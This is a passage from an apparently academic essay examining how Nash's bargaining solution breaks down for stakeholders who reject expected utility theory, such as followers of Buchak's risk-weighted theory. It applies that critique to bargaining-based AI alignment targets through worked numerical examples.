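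The direction of the effect is also odd. We would call both Ben and B risk-averse, but Ben, who maximises expected utility, got less than half of the pie, while B gets more than half of the chances. Ben's utility changes by a smaller percentage than his slice does, whereas B's value changes by about twice the percentage that his chance does.

De Clippel cites a 1969 result of Lloyd Shapley's that, for two people, no solution based on utility pairs alone can be efficient, leave both people better off and stay the same under every order-preserving change of scale.

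So we have to single out a scale. De Clippel stresses that this is true even for expected utility maximisers, because any increasing transformation of a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function still represents the same preferences. The usual scale is special because each lottery's number is the probability-weighted average of its prizes' numbers. B has such a scale in the one-prize problem, $q$, and we could insist on using it.

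This works only because the example is so simple. Add a consolation prize that only B wants, and give it a utility of 0.25 in Buchak's formula. It is then exactly as good for B as a half chance of the main prize, since $0.5^2 = 0.25$. On the square-root scale both have the value 0.5. If that scale worked by averages, a fair coin toss between the consolation prize and the main prize would have the value 0.75, and B would find it as good as a 75 per cent chance of the main prize. Buchak's formula instead gives the coin toss

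$$0.25 + 0.5^2 \times 0.75 = 0.4375,$$

which B finds only as good as a 66 per cent chance of the main prize. No other rescaling can help. A scale that gave every lottery the average value of its prizes would make B an expected utility maximiser, and he isn't one.

### Convexity

On Buchak's scale, the agreements in the one-prize problem correspond to the pairs $(p, (1-p)^2)$. Giving the prize to A for certain yields $(1, 0)$, and giving it to B for certain yields $(0, 1)$. The point halfway between them is $(0.5, 0.5)$, but a coin toss yields $(0.5, 0.25)$. B needs a 71 per cent chance of the prize to reach 0.5, which leaves A with 29 per cent. The set of pairs is therefore not convex.

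There is still only one agreement with the largest product, but Nash's derivation of the product from his axioms fails here. His proof moves the point with the largest product to $(1,1)$, which puts "A gets the prize" at $(3, 0)$ and "B gets the prize" at $(0, 2.25)$. Both are above the line $x_1 + x_2 = 2$, and so is every other lottery that always awards the prize, except the one at $p = 1/3$. The symmetric square in his proof has to stay on or below that line, so it cannot contain these points.

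Convexity alone would not justify the result either. Suppose that B is risk-inclined, with $r(q) = \sqrt{q}$. A coin toss then yields $(0.5, 0.71)$, which is better for B than the midpoint $(0.5, 0.5)$, and the set of pairs (including lotteries in which nobody may get the prize) is convex. Nash's proof then works and gives A a two-thirds chance of the prize. But B still ranks the lotteries exactly as an expected utility maximiser would, so the objection about the scale still applies in full.

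The usual way to handle a non-convex set is to replace it with its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. *Sharing within limits* (2018), which applies bargaining solutions to service providers that pool their resources, describes this as standard practice. It makes good sense when the parties maximise expected utility and the set has gaps because they have only considered deals without lotteries, since taking the hull then amounts to allowing lotteries over those deals.

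In our example, A and B can already agree to toss coins. The hull adds the pair $(0.5, 0.5)$, which has the largest product of any pair in it, but no agreement gives A and B that pair. Nash explicitly requires that some available agreement give both people what the solution assigns them, so using the hull violates his requirement.

### Problems with more than one maximum

Sometimes the product has no single peak. Let A and B both follow Buchak's theory with the same weighting function, made of straight lines through these points:

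| Chance of the prize | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 1 |

Both bargainers give a 25 per cent chance more weight than its probability and a 75 per cent chance less. At $p = 0.25$ the product is $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$, and it is the same at $p = 0.75$. At $p = 0.5$ it is $0.45 \times 0.45 = 0.2025$. The product rises until $p = 0.25$, falls until $p = 0.5$, rises again until $p = 0.75$ and then falls, so its only maxima are at $p = 0.25$ and $p = 0.75$.

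A and B have identical preferences and prospects, yet each maximum gives one of them three times the other's chance of the prize. Nash's symmetry axiom requires $p = 0.5$, which has a lower product than either maximum. His proof excludes ties by using the midpoint, here $(0.5, 0.5)$ with a product of 0.25, but again no lottery reaches it. Tossing a coin to decide between the two tied agreements gives each bargainer an even chance of the prize, which is the same as agreeing on $p = 0.5$.

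For expected utility maximisers, by contrast, a coin toss between two tied agreements can raise the Nash product. *Rational Bargaining* (Peitler, 2024) considers a set containing every pair of utilities between 0 and 1 in which at least one person gets no more than some limit. With a limit of 0.5, the product is largest at $(1, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 1)$, where it is 0.5. If the parties may randomise, a coin toss between these two agreements gives them expected utilities of $(0.75, 0.75)$ and a product of 0.5625, which makes the toss the best agreement by Nash's criterion.

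Economists have studied such sets, usually because the parties are unable or not allowed to randomise, and have found that some of Nash's axioms conflict on them. Peitler gives a case with only three feasible pairs, $(0,0)$, $(1, 0.9)$ and $(0.9, 1)$. Nash's symmetry axiom requires equal utilities, which leaves only $(0,0)$, although both people prefer either of the other two pairs. Peitler therefore weakens the axiom to require only that the set of chosen pairs be symmetric in a symmetric problem, so the two unequal pairs can both be solutions.

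*An Ordinal Bargaining Solution with Fixed-Point Property* describes a choice between uniqueness and strict Pareto optimality, which means that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. In Peitler's first example, an extension of Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule selects the single outcome $(0.5, 0.5)$, even though either person's utility could double without reducing the other's.

Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, drop convexity and allow a solution to contain several agreements. They discuss a condition from Kenneth Arrow in place of independence of irrelevant alternatives. It requires that if some agreements become unavailable but at least one chosen agreement remains, the new solution consists of exactly the chosen agreements that remain.

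Together with efficiency and continuity, Arrow's condition means that the solution picks the top pairs in some complete ranking of utility pairs. Invariance to changes of unit then nearly determines the ranking. Multiplying someone's utility by a constant adds a constant to its logarithm, and a continuous ranking that is unchanged by every such addition must compare weighted sums of logarithms, which is the same as comparing weighted products of utilities. If everyone counts equally, the weights are equal and the ranking uses the Nash product.

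This repair succeeds in deriving the product without convexity. It allows for several maxima, which seems tolerable. But it starts from numbers already assigned to the agreements. The same derivation works whether we gave B the number $q$ or $q^2$, so it cannot determine which to use.

Nakada and Nakamura also weaken Arrow's condition, which gives a larger family of solutions. In one of these, an agreement is excluded only if a single alternative has a higher weighted product for every set of weights under consideration. We can apply this to B, since changing his scale from $q$ to $q^k$ has the same effect as changing his weight. If we accept any $k$ from 1 to 2, the solution contains exactly the values of $p$ from 1/3 to 1/2. This range reflects our uncertainty about the scale, but A and B still have to settle on one lottery.

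### What the utility pairs leave out

Nash plots the utilities of all available agreements and treats the graph as "a complete representation of the essential features of the situation". His axioms refer only to this graph. De Clippel (2015) notes the long-standing objection that Nash's characterisation therefore throws away information about the underlying situation. Critics call the approach welfarist.

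In his 2009 paper, de Clippel shows how much information about a bargaining problem is lost when only the utilities are kept. In his first problem, two people divide up to four dollars in whole-dollar amounts, and both value money in proportion to its amount. Two dollars each is the obvious agreement. In the second, the first person can receive up to 16 dollars and the second person still only up to four. In the third, they share four apples and four bananas, and one of them cares only about how many pieces of fruit he gets while the other prefers a balanced mix. If lotteries are allowed and the units of utility are chosen suitably, all three problems have the same set of possible utility pairs, a triangle with corners at $(0,0)$, $(4,0)$ and $(0,4)$. Nash's solution must therefore be $(2,2)$ in each. In the second problem, a coin toss between 16 dollars for the first person and four dollars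 for the second achieves this, giving the first person eight dollars on average and the second person two.

In *The probability to reach an agreement as a foundation for axiomatic bargaining*, Bastianello and LiCalzi (2018) object to the same feature because they doubt that attitudes to risk are the only thing that should matter. Volij and Winter's poker chips also illustrate this feature.

These objections apply even if everyone maximises expected utility, and a defender of Nash can accept their consequences. When everyone does maximise expected utility, the graph at least contains everything needed to work out what a further lottery would do. Each person is indifferent between two agreements with the same utility pair, so by independence either agreement can replace the other in any lottery.

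For B this fails. Consider two agreements:

- A and B toss a fair coin for the main prize.
- B takes the consolation prize, and a fair coin decides whether A gets the main prize or nobody does.

Both agreements have the pair $(0.5, 0.25)$ on Buchak's scale. Now suppose that a second coin toss decides whether to carry out the agreement or give B the main prize. With the first agreement, B now has a 75 per cent chance of the main prize, and this gamble is worth 0.5625 to him. With the second, he has an even chance of the main prize or the consolation prize, and this gamble is worth 0.4375 to him. A's value is 0.25 in both cases. The two agreements share a point on the graph, but randomising leads to a different point from each, so a theorist cannot tell from the graph alone which points randomising can reach.

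De Clippel responds to the welfarist objection by restating Nash's axioms in terms of goods and preferences, and he proves that Nash's rule is still the only one that satisfies them. He needs one extra axiom, that the solution should depend only on how people rank feasible options. From these axioms he first derives that two people who want an indivisible prize must have equal chances of it, even if the prize would be something different for each of them.

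The rest of the proof extends this result to every other problem. It starts with the agreement that has the largest Nash product and adds two hypothetical outcomes. One gives the first person twice her gain from that agreement and the second person nothing, and the other does the reverse. The enlarged problem is like a contest over an indivisible prize, so its solution is a coin toss between the two added outcomes. Each person finds the coin toss exactly as good as the original agreement, because half a chance of twice the gain has the same expected utility as the gain itself. The original agreement must therefore also be a solution, and it remains one when we remove the added outcomes.

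With $r(q) = q^2$, B values a half chance of twice the gain at only half the gain. He therefore prefers the original agreement to the coin toss, and the proof fails because it requires him to be indifferent between them. De Clippel says he could not adapt his arguments to preferences outside expected utility, and he left the extension for future research.

### Does a theory supply its own scale?

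A follower of Buchak could say that B's scale is not arbitrary, because Buchak's theorem singles it out. On this view, $q^2$ is the correct value of a chance $q$ of the main prize, because B finds a half chance of the prize as good as a sure thing with a quarter of its utility. Taking the square root would make the numbers more convenient for Nash's argument but would misdescribe B.

This is a fair point about B's preferences as a whole, but the evidence for $q^2$ comes from how he ranks lotteries against sure outcomes that he places between nothing and the prize. No such outcomes are available in the original problem. Suppose C, who maximises expected utility, takes B's place. B and C rank all the feasible lotteries the same way and differ only in how they rank lotteries against an unavailable consolation prize. Yet B gets a two-thirds chance of the prize, while C gets a one-half chance.

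That violates de Clippel's axiom that only preferences over feasible options should count. He leaves readers to decide whether to accept the axiom, but he gives a good reason to accept it. If people negotiate under fixed rules that can only end in feasible outcomes, and game theory predicts the result, then their preferences over infeasible options cannot affect that result. Someone who uses Buchak's scale has to explain why those preferences should affect it here.

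The scale would also have to justify the way Nash's formula trades one person's gain against another's. Near the solution, the formula treats a 1 per cent rise in A's gain as making up for a 1 per cent fall in B's. For expected utility maximisers, these percentages have a meaning in terms of choice, because a 1 per cent risk of ending up at the disagreement point reduces anyone's gain by exactly 1 per cent. On Buchak's scale, the same risk reduces the value B places on any chance of the prize by about 2 per cent. To say that B loses more when a deal becomes less certain, and that a fair compromise should take this into account, would be a new claim about fairness that doesn't follow from Buchak's proof that the scale is unique. Rubinstein and colleagues avoid the issue by restating Nash's rule solely in terms of preferences over lotteries.

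### How the other theories fare

The maxmin rule for unknown probabilities undermines Nash's argument less than Buchak's theory does, since a person who follows it still has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. She values a lottery over agreements at least as highly as the weighted average of their utilities, and sometimes more highly. Suppose that a draw from an urn with black and yellow balls in an unknown proportion decides who gets a prize worth 1 to each person. If A wins on black and B on yellow, both value the deal at 0, because each considers the worst possible proportion. The same is true if they swap colours. But if a coin toss decides who has which colour, each wins with probability 1/2 whatever is in the urn, so the pair of utilities rises from $(0,0)$ to $(0.5, 0.5)$. The Nash product therefore cannot be maximised at two different utility pairs, since an equal mixture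 would give both people at least the midpoint, and so a higher product. The utility pairs alone still don't determine what a mixture is worth, because mixing a deal worth $(0,0)$ with an exact copy of itself still gives $(0,0)$.

Incomplete preferences cause no trouble in the one-prize problem, because everyone can compare a larger chance with a smaller one. They do cause trouble when the consolation prize is added. Suppose B receives it whenever A wins, and two utility functions together represent his preferences. One assigns the consolation prize a quarter of the main prize's utility, and the other assigns it half. With the first function, the Nash product is largest when A wins with probability 2/3. With the second, it is largest when she wins for certain. B's preferences do not favour either function, so there are two graphs, each with a different solution.

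If B instead gives the main prize absolute priority over the consolation prize, continuity fails, and representing his preferences takes two numbers for each outcome. Applying Nash's formula to the first number alone gives A and B equal chances of the main prize, however much B likes the consolation prize. The formula fails more completely if B is so averse to risk that he judges every lottery by its worst outcome. Any chance of the prize short of certainty is then worth 0 to him, so the product is 0 for every $p$, including $p = 0$, where A gets nothing. All agreements therefore tie, and the formula gives no guidance.

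| Theory | Axiom given up | Fixed utility scale? | Do lotteries give the average? | Do utility pairs suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buchak's and Yaari's theories | independence | only if we accept the theory's own scale | no, and the product can have several maxima | no |
| Weighted-linear utility | independence | only if we accept the theory's own scale | no, though the value lies between those of the two agreements | no |
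| Maxmin expected utility | independence, when probabilities are unknown | yes, from lotteries with known probabilities | no, but never less than the average | no |
| Several utility functions | completeness | no, each function has its own | yes, on each function | no, each function needs its own pairs |
| Absolute priority for one value | continuity | no, each outcome has two numbers | yes, for each number separately | no, a single pair omits the lesser value |
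| Judging lotteries by their worst outcome | continuity and independence | no | no | no |

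## Why the restriction is a problem for AI alignment

Economists who model wage talks can assume that both sides maximise expected utility and then check whether the model predicts what happens. Someone who uses Nash's rule to choose an alignment target needs a different defence of the assumption, because the bargain is meant to take account of what stakeholders think, and they disagree about how to act under uncertainty.

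### Lloyd's case for bargaining

Lloyd starts from the danger that an AI's target might reflect the values of only part of society, and discusses two existing ways to prevent this. The first, based on voting theory, is for AIs to follow the verdicts of an actual or simulated moral parliament whose members represent stakeholders' normative views. Dale and Saad also favour a parliamentary approach in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. The second, based on decision theory, is for AIs to maximise socially expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral view supports choosing it, and the natural way to apply the idea to a society is to average over stakeholders' views.

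Lloyd argues that both proposals fail to select attractive compromises when they exist, and he defends a target based on bargaining instead. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) gives an example of how this can happen. The paper is about one person who is unsure which moral theory is correct, but the example works equally well for a group.

Ten giraffes are in one mineshaft, 20 canaries are in another, and both shafts are about to flood. You can block the first shaft and save only the giraffes, block the second and save only the canaries, or block neither, in which case 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive. A canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's on the philosopher Peter Singer's view, but only a quarter as much, in this example, on Shelly Kagan's.

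| Option | Value on Singer's view | Value on Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither shaft | 16 | 8 |

Suppose that 51 of 100 stakeholders agree with Singer and 49 with Kagan. A majority vote would save the canaries. Averaging across stakeholders would too, since saving the canaries scores 12.65 and blocking neither shaft scores 12.08. Yet blocking neither gives each side four fifths of the most it could get. To apply Nash's rule we need a disagreement point, so suppose that without a deal, a lottery decides whose favourite option the AI carries out, with chances proportional to group size. This lottery is worth 15.1 on Singer's view and 7.45 on Kagan's. Both sides prefer blocking neither shaft to the lottery, and blocking neither is also the Nash solution.

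The objection to parliaments is weaker against versions that let the delegates bargain before they vote, since those delegates could find the compromise too. But we would again need a theory of bargaining to say which compromise they would reach.

Kaczmarek and colleagues adopt Nash's rule and state what it requires. They consider only theories that measure choiceworthiness on an interval scale, whose zero and unit are arbitrary. They stipulate that each theory's representative maximises expected utility when a lottery decides who gets to choose. They say that they restrict the range of theories for simplicity, and that this is common in the field. Other philosophers have proposed separate procedures for other kinds of theory, such as a voting rule for theories that only rank options. Separate procedures are less useful for a society, because stakeholders of different kinds have to reach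 one agreement.

### The same assumption in bargaining between moral theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also assume expected utility, which excludes moral theories with intransitive rankings and theories that handle uncertainty differently, for example by maximin. They think the exclusion matters even if all these theories are implausible, because a person can give some credence to an implausible theory and still need advice.

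They add that maximising expected choiceworthiness has the same gap. The restriction therefore gives Lloyd no reason to return to that proposal. A parliament that only votes does better here, because a member who prefers a safe policy to a risky one can vote for the safe one.

One of their examples shows what the assumption leaves out. James has a fixed charitable budget to divide between fighting poverty and improving animal welfare. He is torn between two moral theories, each of which places much value on only one of the causes, and on both theories the value of a donation is proportional to its size. If James is equally confident in both theories and the disagreement point gives each its worst result, the Nash solution is to split the budget evenly. But tossing a coin and giving everything to the winning cause is equally good by Nash's rule, because it has the same expected utility on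 each theory as the split.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be equally happy to toss a coin for the whole budget. They infer that either the value of a donation is not proportional to its size in such cases, or splitting is not better after all. Buchak's theory allows another explanation, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model excludes. If each moral theory handled risk with $r(p) = p^2$, it would value half the budget for certain at 0.5 and a coin toss for the whole budget at 0.25, even though value is still proportional to money.

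In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, partly because of this example. According to Kaczmarek and colleagues, the version published in 2024 concludes instead that the bargaining approach is neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

### The problem as an argument

We can state the difficulty for a target based on Nash's rule as four premises:

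1. An alignment target should not presuppose one side of a reasonable normative dispute.
2. Whether to maximise expected utility is such a dispute.
3. Some stakeholders reject expected utility maximisation.
4. Nash's rule is undefined for bargains that include them.

If all four are true, designers who use the rule must either leave these stakeholders out or treat them as if they agreed with the other side. Either way, the designers build into the target the assumption that expected utility theory is right.

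In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) give a reason to want neutrality. They hold that everyone who stands to be affected by an AI system should have good reason to accept its outputs. They argue that crowdsourcing, reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's ratings of its answers) and constitutional AI (training a model to follow written principles) all fail this test on morally controversial questions. A stakeholder who rejects expected utility could likewise object that she has no good reason to accept a bargain that ignores her view of risk.

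Taken literally, though, premise 1 would rule out every alignment target, because all of them presuppose something controversial. People can reasonably reject independence of irrelevant alternatives or disagree about the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three candidates for that point (the worst available result for each party, a lottery over whose favourite option wins, and doing nothing) and find no fact that settles which is right. Rival methods are not neutral either. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) observe in *Intuitions of Compromise* that adding up utilities is the most commonly accepted way to find a compromise and seems theory-neutral, although it has an important contractualist alternative.

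A weaker version is more plausible, namely that designers should not take a side on how an AI ought to act if they could avoid it without giving up too much. The excluded stakeholders then have a strong complaint if some other rule can include them and is otherwise about as good as Nash's, but the designers have a defence if every such rule is much worse.

Whether to follow expected utility theory is partly a question of values when a decision affects other people. Two officials may agree on all the facts and care equally about every life, and still disagree about whether to save 200 people for certain or take a one-third chance of saving 600. Neither has made a mistake in arithmetic, so designers who need not be neutral about arithmetic may still need to be neutral about expected utility theory. Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that a person can be morally uncertain about how to handle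 empirical uncertainty. This dispute is easy to overlook because, according to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, an approach that draws on rational choice theory dominates both the theory and the practice of alignment.

**Stakeholders who disagree.** Premise 3 is the easiest to establish. It would be true even if the only stakeholders who disagreed with expected utility theory were the philosophers and economists who defend rival theories. Experiments in which people violate the theory add less support than they might seem to, because some of those people would correct themselves. But the experiments can also miss people who maximise expected utility with their own money but think that a government should guard against the worst case. The number of stakeholders of each kind affects how much the problem matters, but not whether it exists.

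The premise that Nash's rule is undefined for bargainers who are not expected utility maximisers needs the most correction. Nash's rule still applies to someone who follows the maxmin rule, as long as every possible agreement has known probabilities. For stakeholders who have incomplete preferences or follow Buchak's theory, designers can put numbers into the formula, but more than one set of numbers fits their preferences. More accurately, Nash's original rule gives no determinate answer until designers make a further assumption about how to measure these people's gains. Restatements of the rule, such as the one by Rubinstein, Safra and Thomson, may avoid the difficulty, so the premise is about the original rule only.

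With these corrections, the argument shows that designers should justify to the stakeholders any assumption they add, because the assumption can determine what the AI does. The argument does not refute bargaining as a source of alignment targets.

### Agreement on outcomes but not on risk

Dana and Eli assign the same utility as each other to every outcome. An AI can choose a safe policy, worth 4 to each of them, or a risky policy, which has a 50% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 50% chance of leaving them at the disagreement point, worth 0. Dana maximises expected utility, so the risky policy is worth $0.5 \times 10 = 5$ to her. Eli follows Buchak's theory with $r(p) = p^2$, so it is worth $0.5^2 \times 10 = 2.5$ to him.

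| Policy | Dana's value | Eli's value if we treat him like Dana | Product | Eli's own value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 | **16** |
| Risky | 5 | 5 | **25** | 2.5 | 12.5 |

The risky policy maximises the Nash product if we treat both bargainers as expected utility maximisers, but the safe policy does if we use Eli's own valuation. Allowing the AI to randomise between the policies does not change either result.

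Dana and Eli disagree about which policy is better, but in the designer's first set of numbers both get 5 from the risky policy and 4 from the safe one, so there seems to be nothing to bargain over. Eli loses because the designer treated him as if he had Dana's preferences, not because her preference is stronger or her fallback is better.

The result still depends on the scale used for Eli's values, so it doesn't show that the safe policy is the fair one. Raising his values to the power 0.4 preserves his ranking of the two policies and of every lottery over their outcomes, but it gives the risky policy the higher product, 7.21 compared with 6.96 for the safe one.

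The result of applying Nash's rule also depends on how decisions are grouped, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the problem of small worlds. In their example, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and separately whether to spend a million dollars on homeless people or on reducing the risk of human extinction. She is torn between two moral theories that disagree on both questions, and the question with much higher stakes is different for each theory. Under Nash's rule, she would toss a fair coin for each question if she took them separately, but if she treated them as one decision, she would follow each theory on the question where its stakes are higher. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that any way of dividing up decisions, short of considering them all at once, seems arbitrary.

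Attitudes to risk make the division matter even more. Suppose that the AI faces eight choices like the one above, that the risky policies succeed or fail independently, and that the total value is the sum of the results. Eight safe policies are worth 32 to Eli, and eight risky ones are worth about 32.1 to him, because it is unlikely that most will fail. He would turn down any one risky policy by itself, but he prefers the eight risky policies to the eight safe ones. Dana also prefers the eight risky policies, so she and Eli no longer disagree if they bargain over the whole set.

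Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that an agent's options are the plans it can decide on at the time. An AI might be able to decide on very long plans, which would make cases like Dana and Eli's less common. But the gambles in a plan even out only if they are independent and none is large compared with the rest. A single decision that determines how everything else goes would divide Dana and Eli as much as before.

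### Leaving some stakeholders out

A designer could exclude Eli from the bargain. Every designer will exclude some views, such as those that value other people's suffering for its own sake. But Eli wants the same outcomes as Dana, and his only unusual opinion is about how much risk is worth taking to get them. Excluding him would also discard everything else he cares about. If he were the only one of the two who objected to animal experiments, the AI would ignore that objection because of his views on risk.

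Exclusion would be easier to justify if Eli were irrational. The best-known argument for Eli's irrationality is the money pump, according to which anyone who does not maximise expected utility will accept a series of trades that is certain to leave them worse off. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) examines a version about future AI systems, on which sophisticated systems are unlikely to be exploitable in this way and so will probably behave like expected utility maximisers.

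The Allais tickets can be used to build a money pump against Buchak's theory. Suppose a person has the risk function $r(p) = p^2$ and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, one million and five million dollars. She owns a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, five million on tickets 2–11 and one million on tickets 12–100.

1. Before the draw, a dealer offers her a sure million in exchange for the gamble and a small fee. She accepts, because the sure million is worth 1 to her and the gamble 0.9901.
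2. The dealer draws a ticket and reveals only whether its number is above 11. If it is, she gets her million. The gamble would have paid the same, and she has lost the fee.
3. If the number is 11 or lower, the dealer offers to replace her million with a 10 in 11 chance of five million, for another small fee. This chance is worth $(10/11)^2 \times 2 \approx 1.65$ to her, so she accepts.

Whichever ticket comes up, she gets what the original gamble would have paid, minus one or two fees. An expected utility maximiser would not make both swaps, because her preference between a million and the 10 in 11 chance also determines whether she wants the sure million before the draw.

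This argument has two standard answers. If the person looks ahead, she sees that she would swap back in step 3 and that the first fee would buy her nothing, so she keeps the gamble. Alternatively, she can plan to pay for the sure million and refuse the dealer's second offer, and then stick to that plan. Either way, she avoids the loss that was supposed to show she was irrational.

Both answers have a drawback. If she looks ahead, she ends up with the gamble, although before the draw she preferred the sure million. If she sticks to the plan, she turns down an offer that, plan aside, would look better to her at the time. Expected utility theorists can call this a defect, since an expected utility maximiser never has to make such sacrifices. But this is a weaker objection than a guaranteed loss, and people who value keeping to their plans may not accept it. Bales concludes that the exploitation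 argument fails.

Even a successful money pump against Buchak's theory would leave other stakeholders outside the scope of Nash's rule. The person who has no preference between a military career and the priesthood could swap the better-paid military career for the priesthood, and then the priesthood for the worse-paid military career. But she can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already given up. Someone who gives absolute priority to one value satisfies independence, so a pump that exploits violations of independence does not work against her.

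Defending Nash's rule by insisting on independence is also awkward, because the rule itself violates a version of independence, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show. In James's case, giving the whole budget to poverty and giving it all to animal welfare both have a Nash product of 0. Independence implies that a coin toss between two equally good options is no better than either. But the coin toss has a positive Nash product, so the rule ranks it higher. A designer can answer that independence applies to individuals and not to compromises between them, but she then needs an argument for independence that works only for individuals.

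Finally, it is unclear what would follow if Eli were irrational. Elections do not disqualify voters whose preferences are inconsistent. Someone who thinks stakeholders deserve a say because the AI will affect them has a reason to include Eli even if he is irrational.

### Waiting for agreement

Perhaps everyone would accept expected utility after enough reflection. Giving stakeholders time to reflect before they bargain is a good idea in any case. It would remove some mistakes, such as choices that depend on whether experimenters describe the same result as lives saved or as deaths, and it might remove some Allais preferences.

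But there is little reason to expect complete agreement. People who have spent years thinking about Allais's example, including Buchak, still reject independence. Reflection could also lead some expected utility maximisers to change their minds. And if designers can assume that people would eventually agree about risk, it is hard to see why they can't assume the same about animals, liberty and religion, in which case no bargain would be necessary.

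### Treating everyone as an expected utility maximiser

A less drastic option is to keep every stakeholder in the bargain but represent each one who rejects expected utility by the expected utility maximiser who most resembles them. But the closest match depends on which of the stakeholder's preferences the designer looks at.

Suppose that an outcome is worth 4.375 to Eli on Buchak's scale, where the best outcome is worth 10 and disagreement 0. There are at least three ways to give it a utility:

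- The designer takes Eli's own value, 4.375.
- The designer asks what chance of the best outcome, with disagreement otherwise, would be equally good. Eli's answer is 66 per cent, which gives a utility of 6.6.
- The designer works in two steps using even chances. Eli finds an even chance of the best outcome or disagreement as good as an outcome worth 2.5 on Buchak's scale, so that outcome gets a utility of 5. He finds an even chance of the best outcome or this one as good as the outcome worth 4.375, which therefore gets 7.5.

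The last two methods both rely on Eli's choices among lotteries, and they would have to agree if Eli were an expected utility maximiser. The choice of method also affects the bargain with Dana. Averaging Eli's own values for outcomes selects the risky policy. If the designer instead asks for equivalent chances of the best outcome, Eli's utility is 6.3 for the safe policy and 5 for the risky one. The Nash products are then 25.3 and 25, so the bargaining solution selects the safe policy.

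An approximation can also produce an agreement that nobody wants. In a variant of the mineshaft case, only 5 giraffes and 9 canaries survive if you block neither shaft. This variant has two stakeholders, one who agrees with Singer about the value of animals and one who agrees with Kagan, and both follow Buchak's theory with $r(p) = p^2$. If they reach no agreement, the AI carries out the favourite option of one of them, chosen by a fair coin toss.

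| | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block neither shaft | 14 | 7.25 |
| Coin toss, as an expected utility maximiser would value it | 15 | 7.5 |
| Coin toss, as these stakeholders value it | 12.5 | 6.25 |

A designer who treats both stakeholders as expected utility maximisers concludes that they would rather toss the coin, so Nash's rule selects the coin toss. In fact, both would rather block neither shaft. The designer has therefore overruled both of them and violated the efficiency condition that Nash's rule is supposed to satisfy.

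Approximation would be unnecessary if a finer description of the outcomes could turn Eli into an expected utility maximiser, as Pettigrew's defence of the orthodox theory suggests. Losing a gamble that he could have avoided may be worse for Eli than having no agreement. Let $x$ be the utility of such a loss. The risky policy then has an expected utility of $5 + x/2$ for him, and he prefers the safe policy whenever $x$ is below −2. But this preference doesn't determine which policy the Nash solution selects. If $x$ is −3, the risky policy has a Nash product of 17.5 and wins, and if $x$ is −5, its product is 12.5 and the safe policy wins. To measure $x$ in the usual way, the designer would have to include this loss as a prize in other lotteries. One of these would have to give it to Eli for certain, which is impossible because nobody can be certain to lose a gamble.

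A designer cannot avoid the dispute by counting only how stakeholders rank outcomes that involve no risk. Dana and Eli both rank the best outcome above the safe policy and the safe policy above disagreement, but this ranking contains too little information for Nash's rule. The designer could ask how much better one outcome is than another, without mentioning lotteries, and both would report values of 10, 4 and 0. But these values do not determine whether an even chance of 10 is better than a sure 4, which is what the AI has to decide. If the designer settles this by taking the average, she is again treating Eli as if he had Dana's attitude to risk. Almost everything an AI does has uncertain consequences, so if its target ignored stakeholders' attitudes to risk, the designer's own attitude would determine most decisions.

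## The Nash solution restated in terms of preferences

A designer who uses Nash's formula has to choose utilities for Eli, and the choice can change the result. Rubinstein and colleagues define the Nash solution using only which lotteries each bargainer prefers, so we can also apply it to people like Eli.

### What the product means

Their complaint about Nash's formula applies even when everyone maximises expected utility. A single von Neumann–Morgenstern utility has a clear meaning. The 0.7 for a week in Oslo, for example, stood for a 70 per cent chance of Rome. But if a second traveller's utility for the same week is 0.5, the product is 0.35, which is not the chance of anything either traveller faces. Bastianello and LiCalzi quote the 1992 paper's remark that "the meaning of the product of two von Neumann–Morgenstern utility numbers is unclear". They think this is one reason why economists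 often use Nash's formula to predict how negotiations end, while hardly anybody uses it in a real dispute. It is hard to recommend an agreement on the ground that it maximises a quantity the people involved can't make sense of.

Rubinstein and colleagues work directly with the agreements and preferences instead of turning them into a graph of utility pairs, so dollars and bananas remain distinct. Grant and Kajii call this a more natural setting in *A cardinal characterization of the Rubinstein-Safra-Thomson axiomatic bargaining theory*.

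### The definition

The definition uses only one kind of lottery. Write $px$ for the lottery that gives agreement $x$ with probability $p$ and disagreement otherwise. An agreement $y$ is an ordinal Nash solution if, for every agreement $x$ and every probability $p$,

$$\text{if } px \succ_1 y, \text{ then } py \succsim_2 x,$$
$$\text{if } px \succ_2 y, \text{ then } py \succsim_1 x.$$

Here $\succ_1$ means that the first person strictly prefers the lottery on the left, and $\succsim_2$ means that the second person finds it at least as good.

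Suppose a union and an employer both expect to settle on a 3 per cent pay rise. The union then demands 5 per cent and takes steps that carry a 10 per cent risk of a ruinous strike. This threat makes sense only if the union prefers a 90 per cent chance of the larger rise to a certain 3 per cent. Even then, the employer can resist if it would rather hold out for 3 per cent at the same risk of a strike than concede 5 per cent. The 3 per cent rise is a solution if each side can resist any such demand from the other in this way, whatever the level of risk.

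In the example of Ann and Ben's pie, her utility is her share and his is the square root of his share. Suppose they expect an even split, and Ann demands 60 per cent at a 13 per cent risk of breakdown. Her expected utility is $0.87 \times 0.6 = 0.522$, compared with 0.5 from the even split. Ben gets $0.87 \times \sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.615$ if he insists on half at the same risk and $\sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.632$ if he gives in, so he gives in. The even split therefore fails the test and is not a solution.

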